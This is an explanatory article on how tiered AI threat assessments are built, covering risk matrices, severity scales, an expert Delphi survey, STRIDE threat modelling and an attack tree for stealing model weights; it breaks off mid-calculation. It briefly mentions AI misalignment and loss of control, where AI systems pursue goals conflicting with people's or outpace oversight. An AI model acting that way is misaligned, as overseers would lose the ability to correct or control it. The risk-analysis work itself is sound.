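# Rating AI Threats by Severity and Likelihood: How Tiered Assessments Are Built and How Far Their Ratings Can Be Trusted

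## What a tiered threat assessment is and what it claims

A tiered threat assessment lists several ways in which advanced AI could cause serious harm and gives each one a label, usually critical, high or medium. Governments, AI developers and research groups write such assessments to help people with limited time and money decide which dangers to deal with first. American military engineers began sorting hazards this way, by severity in the 1960s and by probability in the 1970s, and companies and governments later adopted the practice for their own lists of risks.

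Suppose that a government adviser receives this invented assessment:

| Threat | Tier | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | High | Attacks are frequent and growing |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Critical | An attack could kill millions |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Critical | The damage might be permanent |
| Concentration of power through AI | Medium | Slow, and hard to assess |

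The adviser might agree with every rating and still not know what the author believes. Cyberattack is rated high because attacks are common. Biological weapons are rated critical because one attack could be enormous, whether or not anyone is likely to attempt it. "Medium" for concentration of power may mean that the author thinks the danger is moderate, or only that the author found it hard to judge. The table doesn't give the number of deaths that separates critical from high, or the number of years the ratings cover.

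### Threats, scenarios and harm

Each row names a threat vector, or threat for short, which is one distinct route by which AI could lead to serious harm. The name alone is too broad to rate. "AI-assisted cyberattack" covers both a convincing phishing email and the loss of a city's water supply, and no single probability fits both. Raters therefore need a scenario, the specific course of events they are rating. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country, consists of such scenarios. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises one in which an attacker enters a water company's control systems and releases destructive malware, the company can no longer monitor or control its plant, and recovery could take several months. This is enough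 detail for a rater to start estimating how many people would fall ill.

A threat's rating depends on which scenario assessors choose to represent it. British officials look for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. A milder version of the same water attack would be less severe and more likely.

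Severity is how much harm follows if the scenario happens. Likelihood is how probable the scenario is within a stated period, expressed in words or as a number. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, a page on an earlier edition of the register, defines it more precisely as the percentage chance that the reasonable worst case occurs at least once in the assessment period. The UK government uses two years for malicious risks, which it says change quickly, and five years for the rest. A cyberattack and a flood can therefore both have a likelihood of 10% but different chances of happening in any given year. If the yearly chance is constant, 10% over two years is about 5.1% a year, and 10% over five years is about 2.1%.

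Expected harm brings severity and likelihood together in one quantity. It is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of the harm, summed over the outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Some made-up figures for the next five years show why a reasonable worst case can't stand in for expected harm. If there is a 25% chance of a cyberattack that kills 100 people and a 5% chance of one that kills 2,000, expected harm from cyberattacks is 25 + 100 = 125 deaths. A 1% chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people gives 1,000 expected deaths, eight times as many, although the biological attack is one-thirtieth as likely. Adding a 0.1% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million raises expected harm from biological weapons to 11,000 deaths, and 10,000 of those come from an outcome that a rater might have dropped as an unlikely extreme. A reasonable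 worst case is one term of the sum, chosen because emergency planners can prepare for it.

A tier is the final label a threat receives. An author may intend tiers to reflect expected harm, or mainly the worst case with little weight on likelihood, and the words "critical" and "high" fit either meaning.

### Three types of scale

The conclusions a reader can draw from a rating depend on the type of scale used. An ordinal scale ranks threats but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current American military safety standard, uses an ordinal scale with four severity categories. Category 1, Catastrophic, covers any death or a loss of at least $10 million. Category 2, Critical, covers injuries such as permanent partial disability, or a loss of between $1 million and $10 million. Categories 3 and 4, Marginal and Negligible, cover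 lesser injuries and smaller losses. Because the scale is ordinal, a reader can't conclude that category 2 is half as bad as category 1. The top category is also too broad to distinguish among the most severe AI threats. A cyberattack that kills one hospital patient and a pandemic that kills millions both fall into category 1.

An interval scale, such as calendar years, has equal steps but no true zero. The gap between forecasts of 2028 and 2030 equals the gap between 2030 and 2032, but it makes no sense to call one year some percentage greater than another. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing, so 2,000 deaths are twice as many as 1,000. Probabilities, deaths and sums of money are ratio quantities, so it is legitimate to multiply them to calculate expected harm. The ratings "critical", "high" and "medium" are ordinal. Two "high" threats do not add up to one "critical" threat, and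 moving a threat from "high" to "medium" does not represent any particular reduction in danger.

### How to read a risk matrix

Most assessors get from severity and likelihood to a tier with a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a tier to each pair of levels. The Department of Defense uses this one:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
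| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

To use the table, an engineer picks the column for severity and the row for probability, then reads the tier from the cell where they meet. A fault that could kill someone (Catastrophic) and is unlikely but possible in the life of the equipment (Remote) is rated Serious. If better evidence lowers its probability to Improbable, the rating drops to Medium.

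"Critical" is a column heading here that marks a level of severity, and the top risk tier is High. A hazard in this system can therefore be Critical in severity and Medium in risk. In the invented assessment, "critical" was the top tier. Anyone who carries a label from one document to another has to check whether it refers to a severity level or a tier.

Each rating also covers a wide range of risks. Medium includes both a possible death at odds below one in a million and a minor loss that happens all the time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for safety engineers, says that where the axes carry numbers, adjacent bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so the risk inside one cell can vary by a factor of 100. The ministry calls the matrix a coarse tool and tells engineers to use it after they have estimated the likelihood and severity of each accident.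 The matrix can also sort those estimates wrongly, for mathematical reasons that need a fuller explanation.

The British national matrix has five levels on each axis. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic, and officials set it by the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. The UK government rates a future pandemic as catastrophic in impact and 5–25% likely.

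### From weapons programmes to AI

The oldest ancestor of tiered threat assessment is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and work out what would follow from each failure. The US military issued a guideline on it in 1949, according to Rausand and Haugen's *History of Risk Assessment*. A separate standard for system safety followed in 1969. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a slide presentation by an Air Force specialist and a Raytheon engineer (McAllister and Turner), traces that standard's development. The 1969 version had hazard levels but no matrix. The 1977 revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements*, added probability levels and defined risk as an expression of possible loss in terms of both severity and probability.

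The grid came a little later. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) has engineers rank each failure by its severity and probability combined, and it includes an example criticality matrix. The safety standard added matrices in 1984, then numerical matrices and levels of risk acceptance in 1993.

Those numbers are less scientific in origin than they look. According to McAllister and Turner, a committee chose them. It had too few levels to use tenfold steps throughout, so it skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and seemed out of reach. The 2012 standard still puts the upper limit of "Improbable" at about one in a million. A boundary set by convention can still work well, as long as people don't treat it as a finding.

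General management standards gave companies a common process for every kind of risk, and broadened the meaning of "risk" in doing so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the definitions in two standards. ISO 31000, written for any organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company's risk register may use the broad definition and rate a threat by its effect on the company, but an assessment of AI threats to the public needs the narrow one.

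Governments applied the method to whole countries; the UK published its first national register in 2008. AI does not fit the matrix well, because the matrix is for acute risks, which are discrete events with a beginning and an end. The UK government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a separate method. Officials must still show how AI worsens the acute risks, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his answer.

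The distinction between acute and chronic threats matters for the invented assessment. A biological attack either happens within five years or it doesn't, but concentration of power may not happen on any particular date. Its likelihood has no clear meaning until somebody writes a scenario with a recognisable end point, such as a named set of firms or officials no longer being answerable to courts or voters.

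Researchers have nonetheless applied the national method to AI threats. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an exercise in which 64 experts rated five AI threats to Australia using the British methodology. They estimated a 40–50% chance over five years that AI would give people harmful access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioweapons or advanced cyberattacks. If that happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. They put the chance of loss of control at 10–20%, and the article calls this threat comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence.

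That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two percentages, though they overlap, are probabilities of different kinds of event. The Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm above nine deaths or $20 million. The British figure of 5–25% is for one very bad pandemic, in which up to half the population has symptoms. A pandemic that kills more than nine people is surely more likely than the British worst case. In a larger exercise of the same general type, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on probability and severity over three rounds, and dangerous capabilities were again among the sources of the most severe harm.

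Ratings of AI threats have less data behind them than ratings of weapons, even though the grid looks the same. An engineer who rates a brake assembly may have a fleet of vehicles and a record of accidents, and the Department of Defense generally prefers such data to verbal judgement. Ziosi and colleagues point out that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control.

### A threat, a model or a flaw

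The same labels are also used for quite different things. In a threat assessment, a "critical" rating for "cyber" means that AI-assisted cyberattacks are among the worst dangers facing a country or the world. That judgement accounts for attackers, defenders and everything else that affects whether harm occurs.

An AI developer who uses the word "critical" may be describing what one model can do. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier AI companies currently rely on these thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A model can cross a threshold while it is still in a laboratory where no attacker can reach it. Its capability is then critical even though it immediately contributes almost nothing to cyberattacks.

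Finally, a security analyst may be describing a flaw in a particular piece of software, such as one that lets a stranger take over an AI email assistant. Analysts score such flaws on their own scales. A flaw may deserve the top score even if it threatens only forty users, all of whom are safe once the vendor repairs it.

The term "threat modelling" is also ambiguous. In cybersecurity, it means working out the threats posed to a system. In AI risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues note, people sometimes use it for threats that the AI system poses to society. Two specialists can therefore believe they have agreed on a threat model when they mean different things by it.

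### What the tiers are for, and the order of work

People use tiers to decide where to spend effort, when to stop a release and what to tell the public, and each decision has different requirements. A tier is only a starting point for spending decisions, because a budget holder also needs to know how much harm the next million pounds would prevent. A high-tier threat that nobody knows how to reduce may be a worse use of the money than a medium one with a cheap remedy. Release decisions need a fixed limit. The Department of Defense requires the proper authority to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the users must formally concur for Serious and High risks. The public needs the scenario more than the label, because people prepare for specific events such as a power cut or a water shortage. The British register provides such scenarios mainly for businesses,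 voluntary groups and emergency planners.

Ziosi and colleagues set out the order of the work as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and an assessment of the biological weapons row would roughly follow it. The assessors first fix the purpose, the period and the severity scale, and give each level of the scale an anchor, a concrete description such as "more than 1 million deaths". They do this before rating anything so that nobody adjusts the scale to suit a favourite threat. Then they choose the threats and write the scenario. Next they build the threat model, in the AI sense, which describes who would attempt the attack, by which steps, against which defences, and at which steps an AI system would help. Finally, they rate severity and likelihood separately and combine the two into a tier.

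The assessors then test the result. The UK government, for example, has panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies challenge its ratings, partly to avoid groupthink. Where the evidence allows, assessors replace verbal levels with probabilities and quantities of harm. If the risk is unacceptable, they look for ways to reduce it and assess it again. The process continues after release, because accident reports and experience with similar systems may show that the first rating was too high or too low. If the rating changes, the military standard requires the responsible authority to accept the risk again.

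## Choosing the threats and setting the severity scale

Anyone who needs a list of AI threats can borrow one from an existing catalogue, such as the widely cited MIT AI Risk Repository. It gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them under 24 headings, which range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons, unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used those headings for its survey in late 2025. Borrowing a list saves time and makes it harder to overlook a threat, but it also means accepting someone else's decisions about where one threat ends and the next begins, and those decisions affect the ratings.

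### What recent lists include

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a much shorter list in September 2026. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, its five priority threats are cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's own, is one way people could lose control. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* quotes the institute describing another, in which AI systems devise strategies that institutions can't evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond. That could happen even if the systems did what their owners wanted.

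*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, sorts risks into five groups by their main impact: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. "Social cognition and structure" covers slow changes in employment, education and people's ability to think for themselves.

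| Threat | MIT AI Risk Repository | Turing Institute | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Shares a heading with weapons | Yes | Under misuse and crime |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Share a heading with cyberattack | Yes | Split between misuse and catastrophic risks |
| Loss of control | Under misalignment and dangerous capabilities | Yes, with misalignment separate | Under catastrophic risks |
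| Election interference | Under disinformation and influence | Under democratic instability | Under information integrity |
| Job losses | Yes | No | Under social cognition and structure |
| Concentration of power | Yes | No | No separate entry |
| Military AI | Under weapons | No | Excluded |
| Environmental harm | Yes | No | No |

An assessor may leave a threat off a list for reasons other than thinking it small. The World Internet Conference calls military AI an important part of the subject but leaves it out to keep to civilian uses. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk includes military use of autonomous weapons among its concerns, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. An assessor should therefore publish the exclusions with the list and give the reason for each.

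Older overviews also use different headings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one that divides the subject into misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and another that uses societal harms, misuse and loss of control. None of these divisions is wrong, but a heading such as "catastrophic and existential risks" causes trouble in a tiered assessment because anyone who puts a threat under it has started rating its severity before seeing the scale.

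AI developers write their own lists of threats, and the risk researcher Andrew Maynard argues that these leave some risks that no one is responsible for. His preprint *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, from Future of Being Human, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He rewrote the preprint from a version drafted with an AI model.

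Persuasion is one of Maynard's examples. In December 2023 OpenAI listed it as one of four tracked risks, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed it because the framework now covered only severe harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard accepts that these measures were real, but objects that the company published no thresholds for them and committed to no response in advance. In May 2026 OpenAI brought back much of the same risk as "harmful manipulation", in a framework written to meet new Californian and European requirements. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime.

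This company's handling of one risk shows how a severity threshold can remove a threat before anyone rates it, though a single case can't prove a general rule. Persuasion that swings a national election might kill nobody and destroy no property, so a threshold stated in deaths and dollars would exclude it. It is still reasonable to keep a framework for severe harms short.

### How splitting and overlap change the ratings

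Suppose an assessment uses this rule: an attack that could kill a million people is critical if its likelihood over five years is above 5%, and high if it is between 1% and 5%. The assessor thinks that governments, terrorist groups and lone individuals each have a 2% chance of carrying out such an attack with a biological weapon and AI assistance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one attack is

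1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

and "AI-assisted biological weapons" is critical. If the assessor lists the three kinds of attacker separately, each has a likelihood of 2% and is merely high. The danger is the same, but a minister who reads only the critical rows will no longer see biological weapons at all.

Splitting a threat into narrower ones can also lower its severity rating. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs $120 billion over five years and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. If raters split the fraud into three kinds that cost $40 billion each, none of them is rated catastrophic. This happens when severity is the total loss from many small events. Splitting doesn't lower the severity of a single pandemic, because it kills the same number of people whichever category it is put in.

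The opposite can also happen. A rater who reads "cyberattack" and thinks of ordinary hacking will probably rate a separate row for attacks on power grids as more severe. Broad headings hide such differences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its heading "weapons & cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf AI tool. The researchers kept the headings broad because a finer division would have overburdened the experts. They tried only one division, so their results can't show how much another would have changed the ranking.

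Overlap creates a different error. In the same survey, "weapons & cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. To combine two overlapping threats, an assessor has to subtract the part they share:

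P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The experts put the five-year chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of these two threats could be from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe is also a capabilities catastrophe, to 42.5%, if the two never coincide. The experts weren't asked about the overlap, so we can't tell where in that range their estimate would fall.

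"Competitive dynamics", another of the 24 headings, overlaps with almost all the others, because a race between developers does much of its damage by making other threats more likely. For instance, a company might release an unsafe model to beat a rival. If a terrorist then used the model to build a weapon, the same deaths could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. A policymaker may want to compare causes, since competition might be easier to regulate than terrorism. That calls for a separate list of causes, because combining it with the list of harms would count the same deaths more than once.

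Assessors can check their rows by writing down a dozen specific events and trying to put each one in exactly one row. If an event fits two rows, the assessor can merge them or write a rule for which takes precedence. If a row holds events with very different attackers, defences or death tolls, it probably needs splitting. The assessor should then try at least one other reasonable division and report any tier that changes.

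### One label, many outcomes

Even a well-defined row covers a wide range of outcomes, from a phishing email to the loss of a city's water supply. An attack in November 2026 fell between these extremes, leading the British government to take some work and pensions services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre said that month that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years.

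"Loss of control" is even less definite. The phrase appears in Californian legislation and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says that policymakers have no shared understanding of what it concretely means. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) respond by separating degrees of loss of control, so that people using the phrase can check whether they mean the same thing.

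The assessor then has to decide which outcome to rate. Suppose a rater spreads 100 points over the possible results of AI-assisted cyberattacks in the next five years:

| Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 5 |

A rater who is asked for the typical case answers "substantial". If asked for a bad but plausible case, the same rater answers "severe", provided they dismiss the 5% chance of catastrophe as an unlikely extreme. If asked for the whole distribution, they also report that 5% chance. The same beliefs produce three different ratings, so a table that mixes these methods can rank threats in an order that nobody believes.

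The typical case is useful for planning routine work, such as how many fraud investigators to hire. A bad but plausible case suits emergency planners, as in the UK's national register, but raters may disagree about what counts as plausible. A distribution is best for comparing AI threats because it keeps the rare outcomes that can account for most of the expected harm. The Delphi survey took this approach. (In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.) Raters have to do more work to give a distribution, and averaging it can discard the extra information. A threat with all 100 points on level 3 has the same average as one with 50 points on level 1 and 50 on level 5, although only the second could be catastrophic.

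The question must also specify whether severity means the harm from one event or the total harm over the period. A typical phishing email does almost no damage, but five years of phishing may cost billions. The Delphi experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, which could mean either.

The World Internet Conference sorts situations by their urgency and potential consequences rather than giving each label a single rating. Situations with the same label can therefore call for different responses. An urgent threat with localised effects calls for rapid containment, while one whose effects could be widespread and hard to reverse calls for testing before release. This helps in choosing a response, but the Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension, so two readers could place the same situation differently.

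### The Delphi survey's severity scale

When the evidence is thin, a severity scale that ranks harms in words alone can be enough. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that severity ratings should be purely ordinal because exact scores for AI harms are often arbitrary or inconsistent. It cites a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, often give the same incident different severity ratings. Ordinal ratings avoid false precision, but they can't be used to calculate expected harm, and raters still need a description of "severe" to apply it consistently.

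The Delphi researchers supplied those descriptions. They adapted earlier scales from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and from the researcher Simon Mylius, then tested the result on six experts who thought aloud as they used it. The full version has ten columns, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
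| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover |
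| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, civil rights and privacy. None covers harm to animals or to AI systems, although "AI welfare" was one of the 24 risks. Several experts said their ratings for it reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers warn against concluding from its low score that it doesn't matter.

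The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that "catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion, but during testing the researchers found that some risks already cause more damage than that every year, citing an estimate of cybercrime losses. They raised the floor to $100 billion and left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. The property column has the same gap. A threat that costs $10 billion a year would fall into it, because the losses add up to $50 billion over the survey's five-year period. One expert might round that up to "catastrophic" and another down to "severe."

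A larger problem is that the columns don't match. Entries in the same row are supposed to be about equally bad, but election interference shares a row with a financial loss of no more than $1 million, and authoritarian lock-in (authoritarian rule that becomes permanent) shares one with a loss of $100 billion. The scale gives both lock-in and an event that kills a million people a 5, though the researchers concede that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If it is, a 1% chance of lock-in is as bad in expectation as 1 million deaths, which is ten times as bad as a 10% chance of an event that kills a million people.

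The mismatch matters more because MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, told experts to rate threats that cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. The most lenient column therefore sets the rating. A cyberattack that kills 300 people and costs $120 billion counts as catastrophic because of its cost, although its deaths alone would make it severe.

### What thresholds imply about deaths and money

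Several thresholds combine a number of deaths with a sum of money, and the ratio between the two varies. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He says that certain frontier AI laws use some of the same thresholds to define a critical incident or risk.

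| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey, start of "severe" | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi survey, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| US military standard, "catastrophic" | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| Casper's definition | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

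These figures show which half of each threshold is easier to reach, not what a life is worth. An event that costs $100 billion reaches the top of the Delphi scale even if no one dies, while Casper's definition gives far more weight to people relative to money.

Attacks that meet Casper's definition can therefore receive different ratings on the Delphi scale, depending on which half of the threshold they cross. One that kills 51 people is only "substantial", while one that causes $1.1 billion in damage is "severe". An attack that seriously injures 60 people but kills nobody might even be rated "minor", because that level covers severe injuries without loss of life. A rater who counts the injured as casualties would choose "substantial".

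Casper doesn't name the laws he has in mind, so an assessor who wants a tier to match a legal duty should take the wording from the statute that applies. That wording determines whether several incidents can be counted together, whether serious injuries are included, and which losses qualify as damage. A legal threshold is also narrower than a severity scale, because it determines only whether a duty applies and doesn't distinguish an incident that kills 60 people from one that kills 6 million.

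### Making the columns agree

An assessor can avoid most of these problems by first choosing an exchange rate between deaths and money, then deriving one column from the other. The scale below uses $10 million per death, the ratio in the US military standard, and sets each boundary 100 times higher than the last. This rate is only an example, and an assessor could use any other as long as they published it.

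| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 10 | Under $100 million |
| 2 | 10 to 999 | $100 million to under $10 billion |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99,999 | $10 billion to under $1 trillion |
| 4 | 100,000 to 9,999,999 | $1 trillion to under $100 trillion |
| 5 | 10 million or more | $100 trillion or more |

The scale has no gaps, and a $50 billion loss falls in level 3. Both halves of Casper's definition fall in level 2, and both halves of OpenAI's fall in level 3. If an event causes both deaths and financial losses, the assessor can combine them into one total by counting 300 deaths, for example, as $3 billion and adding the other damage. The levels are still wide, and level 5 includes both an attack that kills 10 million people and human extinction. An assessor concerned about extinction should give it its own level.

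Harms without a natural unit are harder to place on the scale. The World Internet Conference judges potential consequences by their reach, duration and reversibility, and an assessor can turn the first two into numbers. Suppose an authoritarian government takes over a country of 50 million people for ten years, and the assessor judges that living under it for a year is 1% as bad as losing a year of life. The harm is then equivalent to losing 50 million × 10 × 0.01 = 5 million years of life. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, the takeover is equivalent to 125,000 deaths, or level 4. If the assessor chose 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be equivalent to 12,500 deaths, or level 3.

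The same method applied to 8 billion people for a century gives 200 million deaths at 1% and 20 million at 0.1%, both of which are level 5. A tenfold disagreement about how bad authoritarian rule is therefore doesn't change the rating for permanent global authoritarian rule, but it does change the rating for a temporary national takeover. Some assessors will refuse to convert political freedom into deaths. They can rate harm to democracy separately and publish both ratings, but they will still have to decide how much weight to give each when dividing a budget between two threats.

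## Tracing how harm would happen with methods from security

A severity scale measures the harm at the end of a scenario. To judge how likely that harm is, an assessor first needs a threat model, which describes how the harm could come about. Security engineers developed the routine for building threat models to protect computer systems from intruders. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on securing AI systems, describes the usual sequence, in which the engineer draws the system, names what needs protecting, maps how data moves through the system, and lists the ways someone could attack it.

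This routine works well for the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

### Drawing the system and listing the threats

For a company that sells access to an AI model over the internet, an engineer draws boxes for the customer's browser, the gateway that receives requests, the service that checks who the customer is, and the servers that hold the model, then adds arrows for the data that passes between them. Next, the engineer adds trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Understand threat modeling* places these wherever privilege levels change, meaning wherever a person or program gains the power to see or do more.

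No Starch Press divides such a system into three zones. The customer's side gets low trust because anyone could be typing there. The gateway gets medium trust, and the servers behind it get high trust because the company controls who can reach them. A second diagram covers the company's engineers who train and update the model, whom the analysis would otherwise miss because they never pass through the customer gateway.

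The assets are whatever the company wants to protect, such as the weights, the training data, customers' conversations and a reliable service. The choice of asset affects the rest of the analysis. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, studied how to protect the techniques and know-how behind better AI systems. Weights are enormous files, so a company can watch for large transfers. Such an insight may be in source code, a document or someone's head, and an employee can pass it on in a brief conversation, which network monitoring would do little to stop.

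To list the threats, many engineers use STRIDE, a set of six categories whose initials form the name. Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, traces it to a paper that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published inside Microsoft in April 1999. The categories below follow Microsoft's definitions, with invented examples for the AI company:

| Category | What the attacker breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
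| Spoofing | Proof of identity | A stranger logs in with an engineer's password |
| Tampering | Integrity of data or code | Someone secretly alters the training data |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | An employee denies copying a file, and the company has no log to check |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider obtains the weights |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests shuts out paying customers |
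| Elevation of privilege | Limits on what each user may do | A customer's account gains an administrator's powers |

An engineer using STRIDE goes through a diagram of the system and checks whether any of STRIDE's six types of threat could occur at each box and arrow. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends this method for novices. Microsoft reports that it used to ask trainees to brainstorm and found that a structured list worked much better. STRIDE lists threats without ranking them, and engineers have used separate schemes, such as DREAD and CVSS, for scoring.

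### Profiling the attacker

Whether a listed threat is realistic depends on who would try it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about the theft of model weights and sorted attackers into five levels. No Starch Press sets out the resources at each level:

| Level | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
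| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each level of attacker. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three lower levels but feasible for at least one of the two levels that represent states. An assessment that lists only "hackers could steal the weights" therefore omits the method and the level of attacker, which most affect its likelihood rating.

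The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, and they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. RAND also warns that public records understate what states can do, because most state operations never become public. Assessors therefore have the least evidence about the most dangerous attackers.

### An attack tree for stolen weights

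Once the assessor has an attacker in mind, they can set out the steps of the attack in an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. The attacker needs to complete only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of those under an AND node.

In Schneier's example of a safe, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. The cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, the minimum cost rises only to $60,000, because the thief will switch to another method. The value of a defence therefore depends on how much it raises the cost of the cheapest attack still available.

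An attack tree can also include probabilities. Suppose a well-funded criminal group spends a year trying to steal a model's weights. The figures here are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

- Steal the weights (either path is enough)
  - Outside path (all three steps needed)
    - Get into the company's network: 0.3
    - Reach the servers that hold the weights: 0.1
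    - Copy the weights out before anyone stops it: 0.2
  - Insider path (both steps needed)
    - Recruit an employee with access: 0.02
    - The employee copies the weights before anyone stops it: 0.5

The outside path succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the insider path with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

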